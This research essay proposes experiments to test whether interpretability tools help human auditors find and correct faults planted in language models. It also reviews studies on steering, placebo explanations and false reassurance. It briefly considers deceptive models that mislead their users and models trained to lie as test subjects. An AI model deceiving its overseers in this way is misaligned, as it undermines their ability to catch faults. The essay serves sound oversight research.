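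Other proposals have AI agents do the technical work, but people still have to understand the results. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez imagines a doctor who doubts an AI system's diagnosis and asks why it was made. An agent chooses the interpretability tools, runs them and explains in medical terms what happened inside the model. The doctor might then spot an assumption that doesn't hold for this patient and ask the agent to correct the model. Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps the expert catch errors, and counts it as a failure if it makes people trust a wrong answer. The paper is a research agenda and has no results yet, but measuring success this way calls for an experiment in which some doctors get the explanation and others don't.

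Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want the model itself to teach the user. Over a long conversation, it would infer what the user knows and misunderstands, and adapt its explanations. They value human understanding for its own sake and as a way for people to keep up with increasingly capable systems. To test this approach, they suggest asking users to predict how the model will respond to new examples, or measuring whether users can debug the model faster.

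Such conversations would be harder to test than a fixed display because the user's replies shape the explanation. No two participants receive the same one, so results are difficult to reproduce. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as inexpensive substitutes for people while a method is under development. But the method is eventually meant to teach real people, so human studies are still necessary, even though an AI teacher makes them more expensive.

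This approach also depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues concede that a deceptive model might mislead its student, and that methods which inspect the internals directly may suit high-stakes safety work better. They also suggest combining the two by questioning a model while switching off or amplifying parts of it, and checking whether its explanations match the effects. A person would then have to recognise when the model's explanation conflicts with the evidence from its internals. With models trained to lie, experimenters could measure how often people succeed.

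## Results that would change beliefs about oversight

A study is worth running if the result could change what somebody believes. Here, the belief is that access to a model's internals lets human overseers catch or correct faults they would otherwise miss. Much of the evidence so far, from automatic probes, AI auditors and human teams with no comparison group, doesn't test this belief directly.

### How far one study should move a belief

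Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let *p* be the probability someone gives the belief before a study, and α the chance of a positive result if the belief is false:

belief after a positive result = *p* × power ÷ [*p* × power + (1 − *p*) × α]

belief after a null result = *p*(1 − power) ÷ [*p*(1 − power) + (1 − *p*)(1 − α)]

Suppose someone thinks a tool has a 30% chance of helping, and a study of it has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Out of 1,000 such tools, this person would expect 300 to help, and studies like this one would detect 240 of those and miss 60. Of the 700 that don't help, 35 would produce a false positive and 665 a null result. A positive result should therefore raise the person's belief to about 87%, because 240 of the 275 positive results would come from tools that help. A null result should lower it to about 8%, because only 60 of the 725 null results would.

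A study with about 15 people per group has only about 20% power to detect a rise in success from 40% to 60%. A positive result should raise the same person's belief to about 63%, and a null result should lower it only to about 27%. People who already found interpretability promising can reasonably still think so after a null result from a study this small.

| Belief before the study | After a positive result, 80% power | After a null result, 80% power | After a positive result, 20% power | After a null result, 20% power |
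|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (a sceptic) | 64% | 2% | 31% | 9% |
| 30% | 87% | 8% | 63% | 27% |
| 70% (an optimist) | 97% | 33% | 90% | 66% |

The 5% covers only bad luck in sampling. If the comparison condition is poor, so that people with the tool also get more encouragement or more practice, a useless tool will look helpful more often. Suppose it does so 20% of the time. A positive result from the large study then raises a 30% belief to 63%, no more than a positive result from the study with 15 people per group.

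Power also depends on the size of the benefit. A study with 97 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%, but only about a 10% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 45%. A null result from a study of that size is therefore weak evidence against a small benefit.

### A full trial with planted faults

Six possible studies would provide evidence for or against the belief. Nobody appears to have published a paper proposing any of them, or a preregistration (a public plan that specifies the outcome to be measured and the analysis before the data come in). A study registry or a funder's call for proposals could still contain a proposal for one.

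The simplest of the six studies compares two groups of trained auditors who look for planted faults. Both groups can chat with the model, read transcripts and use an AI assistant that writes test prompts and summarises the replies. One group also has an SAE, the logit lens and steering. Everyone has the same amount of time, so examining features leaves less time for prompting, as in a real audit. The assistant should use the best black-box methods, because those outperformed every interpretability tool when Sheshadri and colleagues tested an AI agent. A comparison group with only a chat window would make the tools look better than they are.

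The experimenters recruit 42 programmers who have worked with language models. Each first audits a practice model without interpretability tools. The experimenters then pair people with similar scores and toss a coin to decide which person in each pair gets the tools.

Both groups train for two days, one in the tools and the other in black-box methods. Existing studies train people for much less time. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants joined a two-hour video call with a review of SAEs, a tutorial on an SAE browser and some practice questions. They then had 30 minutes to explore a model that sorts news articles. That was enough to collect feedback on the browser, but a null result after so little practice would be weak evidence about experienced auditors. In the new trial, everyone takes a test at the end of training, and those who do badly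 stay in the analysis, because dropping them would leave the tool group with only its most talented members.

Each auditor then examines twelve models for two hours each, eight with one planted fault and four without. AuditBench provides the training recipes, but its 14 behaviours are public and an auditor may have read the list, so the experimenters need new faults. They should also plant the faults in several ways, because a single recipe could decide the result. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the training method strongly affects how easily interpretability methods can read a planted behaviour. The models without faults need a similar amount of harmless extra training, or auditors could identify the faulty ones just by detecting that they had been altered.

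Before the auditors start, the experimenters tell them that two thirds of the models are faulty and explain how their answers will be scored. After two hours, each auditor gives a probability that the model has a fault and one description of the fault. A referee who doesn't know the auditor's group compares the description with the answer key. The main outcome is the share of faulty models whose fault the auditor identifies. The experimenters also count how often auditors call a clean model faulty, since a tool that makes people more suspicious could raise that share without improving their judgement.

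The simple design needed 97 people per group. Having each person do several audits reduces that number, although one person's audits resemble each other. If *m* is the number of faulty models each auditor examines, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same auditor, the number of people needed per group is roughly:

*n* = 97 × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] ÷ *m*

With *m* = 8 and ρ = 0.1, this gives 20.6, so 21 people per group are enough. If ρ were 0.3, the trial would need 38 per group. A pilot can estimate ρ and check that auditors without the tools succeed about 40% of the time, which leaves room for improvement.

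The faults are also a sample. A trial with only three could show only that the tools help with those three, however many auditors took part. The analysis should therefore allow for differences between faults as well as between people. Lincroft and colleagues did the equivalent with their quiz questions, so that their estimate would apply beyond the thirteen they wrote.

Each person spends 24 hours on the audits and 16 on training, or one working week. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues used for safety researchers, paying 42 people would cost $252,000, not counting computing or the organisers' time. Programmers without a research record would probably cost less.

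If the group with the tools names 60% of the faults and the other group names 40%, with similar numbers of false alarms, that would be the first good evidence that interpretability tools help human auditors. If both groups name 40%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference will run from about 14 percentage points worse with the tools to 14 points better. An optimist could still believe in a small benefit, but would have to explain why two days of training and favourable conditions didn't produce a large one. If the group with the tools does worse, recordings of its sessions might show whether the tools distracted people, as they sometimes distracted Sheshadri's agent.

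### Faults that nobody planted

A sceptic could accept a positive result from that trial and still doubt that the tools help with real faults, which may leave fainter traces than planted ones. A second trial would keep the same kinds of auditors, tools and time limits but use faults that arose naturally.

The obstacle to controlled user studies is the lack of known correct answers against which to score participants, and Karvonen and colleagues have partly removed it. For each surprising behaviour, their agent tried five to fifteen prompt edits to find the cause. In one case, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" led a model to turn a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. When the agent changed the phrase to "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy. Each investigation costs one or two dollars, so 500 would cost at most $1,000.

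Experimenters could show auditors the original conversation and several possible edits, and ask which edits would change the model's behaviour. Half of the auditors would also have interpretability tools. Karvonen's AI predictors did no better with such tools, even when the target was a reasoning model, but human auditors might.

This key covers only causes that someone can find by editing the prompt. To test for other faults, a company could give outside auditors a model version it had withdrawn because of a problem the public never learned about. Few such models would exist, and the company would have to be willing to discuss them.

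One compromise is to plant faults in models that already have their own irregularities. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) did this with models trained on real patient data, using a language model as the auditor. In earlier work, the same researchers had a language model audit small simulated networks whose contents they knew. It did equally well whether it saw the weights or could only send queries, and they concluded that its ability came from having a calculation tool. This finding may not carry over to large language models, which are much harder to explore with queries, but it is a reason not to assume that more access means better audits.

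A sceptic would find it hard to dismiss a positive result on natural faults, but an optimist could more easily dismiss a null result because the answer key favours faults that prompting can find.

### Real and placebo explanations

The placebo trial adds a third group to the trial with planted faults. This group uses the same interface as the tool group, but the output comes from a copy of the model without the fault, so an auditor who types a new prompt sees plausible features that contain no information about the fault. The experimenters tell everyone beforehand that some people's tools may show irrelevant output, which is honest and gives auditors a reason to check theirs. The 21 additional people would cost another $126,000.

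In the experiment on hotel reviews, a random heatmap helped people almost as much as a real one, and Yoo's AI auditor cited shuffled evidence about as readily as real evidence. People also can't reliably recognise a bad explanation by looking at it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw AI responses one at a time rated those with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

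If auditors do better with the real output than with the placebo, the information in the output helped. If both help equally, a checklist might provide the same benefit more cheaply. If the placebo group does worse than people with no tool, that would mean auditors follow the output even when it is irrelevant, and that they would do better with no tool than with a faulty one.

### A person with the tool or an AI auditor alone

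Overseers also have to decide whether to use people for this work. A fourth study would compare trained auditors who have the tools with an AI agent that has the same access and budget. If an auditor spends two hours on each model at $150 an hour, the agent could spend $300 on computing per model.

The overlap between the faults that people and the agent find matters more than which of them finds more. Suppose the agent finds 60% of the faults and people find 40%. If people find half of the faults the agent misses, the two together find 80%. If people find only faults the agent also finds, adding people to the audit leaves the total at 60%.

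Such a study would help a company divide its budget, but it is a poor test of the belief about internals, because the people and the agent differ in more than their use of the tool. People might find more faults because they have better judgement, and the agent might find more even if the tool helped people a lot. Separating these effects would require a group of people without the tool. Someone must also decide whether to believe the agent's report, and comparing how many faults each side finds doesn't test that skill.

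### Steering or prompting

Oversight includes correcting faults, so a fifth study could ask developers to make one stated change to a customer-service model, such as stopping it from agreeing with customers' false claims about refunds, without changing anything else. Half the developers would use steering controls, and the other half would edit the model's standing instructions. Each developer would have an hour. The experimenters would then test every altered model on new conversations, measuring how often the change worked and what else it affected, including fluency, relevance, factual accuracy and refusals of dangerous requests.

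Automated comparisons suggest that steering would do poorly against prompting. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), no activation steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also having worse side effects, on either of two models. That result depends on how the researchers weighted different kinds of side effect, so a user study should report each kind separately. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compared prompting with Auto Steer, a method by the company Goodfire that picks features from a written request. Prompting was more accurate on models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

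How well steering works also depends on what it is used to change. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits but did much worse when the model had to draw on knowledge about public figures. Across all the tests, steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance to the user's prompt, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting methods.

Researchers can also locate the right information inside a model and still fail to correct its mistakes. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a language model missed some of the hazards it was supposed to detect, although a probe on its activations distinguished hazards from harmless cases almost perfectly. One steering method corrected fewer than half of the missed hazards and broke more than half of the correct detections. It did no better than random interference. The most successful method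 corrected 19 missed hazards and broke four correct detections, leaving 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected.

Side effects can appear far from the intended change, as some specialists in the steering study by Labarta and colleagues feared. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. The effects were widespread and often lopsided. Strengthening one behaviour could amplify a second, while strengthening the second suppressed the first. The effects were also quite predictable, which could help experimenters decide what to test.

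One small user study has compared steering with prompting, although Labarta's informal count of such work didn't include it. In *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025), 14 people used four chatbots in random order for tasks such as choosing gifts or planning a holiday. One chatbot responded only to prompts. The other three also used steering, which users set with a slider in one, calibrated by choosing between pairs of answers in another, and left the system to infer from their messages in the third.

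Participants had rated their preferences beforehand, for example from budget to luxury. The steered chatbots' answers correlated moderately with those ratings (0.44, compared with 0.11 for prompting alone). The comparison favours steering partly because of the interface. A slider labelled from budget to luxury reminds people to state the same preference that the researchers measured. A fairer comparison would give the prompting group the same slider, which would add a sentence to the prompt. Matching someone's taste in restaurants also leaves more room for error than correcting a fault, since nobody has to check that everything else stayed the same.

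A win for steering in the proposed study would therefore be surprising, and would show that skilled users can get more out of steering than automated tests do. If steering lost, the study would add little to what those tests have already shown.

### False reassurance

A tool could help auditors find more faults and still make oversight worse. Suppose that, for every 100 faulty models, auditors without the tool name the fault in 40, remain unsure about 50, and confidently pass 10 as safe. With the tool, they name the fault in 60, remain unsure about 20, and confidently pass 20. If the company keeps testing every model the auditors are unsure about and finds the fault in each, it will release 10 faulty models without the tool and 20 with it.

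The sixth study measures how often auditors give a faulty model less than a 10% probability of being faulty. It can use the same sessions as the trial with planted faults, because auditors in that trial already give a probability that each model is faulty.

The most relevant human evidence comes from fraud detection. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations based on Shapley values, which divide a model's score among the facts it used. To find the contribution of a customer's age, for instance, the method compares the model's score with and without age for every combination of the other facts, then takes a weighted average of the differences. Researchers disagree about whether to simulate a missing fact with zero, the average, values from similar cases, or something else. The paper compared eight versions of the method.

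Thirty-seven people completed 3,735 case reviews. Only five were professional fraud analysts, but 25 already knew about Shapley values. The cases came from five datasets covering fraud, credit, income and maternal health. In each review, participants saw a risk score and the underlying data, usually with a bar chart of the four most influential facts and short comments such as "Age value of 70 is high". They judged whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. The team varied the type of explanation at random for each person and included reviews with no explanation.

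None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but confidence rose. Compared with no explanation, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times as high with the version based on similar cases, 1.55 times with a version based on changes that would alter the model's verdict, and 1.49 times with the one based on averages. The paper's abstract says that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence", which is too strong. All eight estimates were above 1, but the lowest was 1.02, and the results section highlights only the three above.

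The accuracy results are also compatible with a real effect. For the version that raised confidence most, the odds of a correct decision were 0.99 times those with no explanation, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 1.44. If people were right 70% of the time unaided, that interval would correspond to an accuracy of 61% to 77% with the explanation. Some of the added confidence could therefore have been justified. The study also measured confidence across all cases, while false reassurance concerns the cases people get wrong. The study is still a warning for interpretability, because its participants were better informed than most users and became more confident without a detectable gain in accuracy.

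Results from other experiments differ on how general the effect is. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction, then an explanation. The prediction improved their accuracy but left their confidence almost unchanged. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 but their accuracy didn't improve further. However, everyone saw the explanation last, so they may just have grown more comfortable. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 301 people in which longer explanations made them more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

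By contrast, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no effect of explanations on confidence in a study of around 200 people. On a seven-point scale, average confidence was 5.78 with no explanation, 5.70 with an explanation of the AI's verdict, and 5.78 with an explanation of its uncertainty.

Palod and colleagues ran an experiment that is especially useful as a model for the proposed study. They gave people with a high-school education science and maths problems that were too hard for them to check, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. About 25 people saw only the answers, and four groups of the same size each saw a different kind of explanation as well. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement, so they had a reason to be careful. The team defined false trust as:

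false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

In an audit, this would be the share of approved models that are faulty.

False trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, so the paper's results don't support its claim that explanations increased false trust. Readers can also use the published accuracy figures to calculate how often each group accepted right and wrong answers.

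| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The AI's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer was correct | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

One-sided arguments made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, though the increase was larger for right ones. Only showing arguments both for and against an answer gave results that clearly pointed in the desired direction, with people accepting more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The groups were small and the differences for wrong answers may be due to chance, but showing both sides would be easy to test in an audit. An interpretability tool could list evidence that a model is safe beside evidence that something is wrong, and experimenters could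 compare it with a version that shows only one side.

### Why satisfaction should move neither side

A result should raise confidence in a belief only if it is more likely when the belief is true than when it is false. Suppose 80% of users would be satisfied with an interpretability tool whether or not it was useful. Someone who thought the tool had a 30% chance of being useful should still think so after learning that a user was satisfied.

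Users' satisfaction with a tool often doesn't match how well they perform with it. In the PatchLens experiment, PatchLens users tended to rate their experience higher than users of the other tool did, but to score lower on the quiz. Judging by their quiz results, they also overestimated their understanding on six of the nine topics, compared with one topic for the other group. In the fraud study, people found one version of the explanations clearest, but it didn't reliably make them more accurate. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people dealt best with a model's wrong predictions under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

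Dissatisfaction can even be a good sign. After the first PatchLens workshop, a participant with a background in computer science said, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". Confidence fell mainly among participants who had started out most confident. Lincroft and colleagues think these participants had become more realistic, because they were also making competent observations. An auditor who becomes less sure for good reasons is less likely to pass a faulty model.

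Evidence that users are satisfied with a tool shouldn't change either side's views on oversight, but developers should still measure satisfaction, since people won't keep using a tool they hate. Evidence that people can perceive a tool's effects, such as the ratings of steered text that Diallo and colleagues collected, shouldn't change those views either.

### Which results would move whom

How much a trial's result should change someone's belief in the tools depends on how hard the test is. Suppose the trial with planted faults has an 80% chance of a positive result if the tools help with real faults and a 20% chance if they don't, because planted faults are easier to read, and that the corresponding chances for natural faults are 50% and 5%. A sceptic would learn more from a positive result on the harder test, with natural faults, which would raise their belief from 10% to 53%, compared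 with 31% for planted faults. An optimist would learn more from a null result with planted faults, which would lower their belief from 70% to 37%, compared with 55% for natural faults. These chances are invented, but the same pattern will hold whenever planted faults are considerably easier to find with the tools than natural ones.

| Study | Rank for a sceptic | Rank for an optimist | Result that would change most minds |
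|---|---|---|---|
| Natural faults | 1 | 4 | The tools help |
| Planted faults | 2 | 1 | The tools don't help, even here |
| Real and placebo explanations | 3 | 3 | Real output clearly beats the placebo, or fails to |
| Steering or prompting | 4 | 5 | Steering wins with fewer side effects |
| False reassurance | 5 | 2 | The tools make auditors pass faulty models |
| A person with the tool or an AI auditor | 6 | 6 | People find faults the agent misses |

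The lower rankings are less certain. False reassurance ranks high for optimists because it could make them give up the conclusion that oversight improves, even if they are right that the tools find more faults. Sceptics already doubt the benefit, so evidence of harm would change their view less. Steering ranks low for optimists because the automated comparisons should already have lowered their expectations.

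One trial could cover three of the six studies. It would split 63 auditors into three groups, one with the real tools, one with the placebo and one with neither. Experimenters could then measure how much the tools help auditors find planted faults, how much of that benefit comes from the tools' content, and how often each group confidently passes a faulty model. At the same hourly rate, the auditors' time would cost $378,000.
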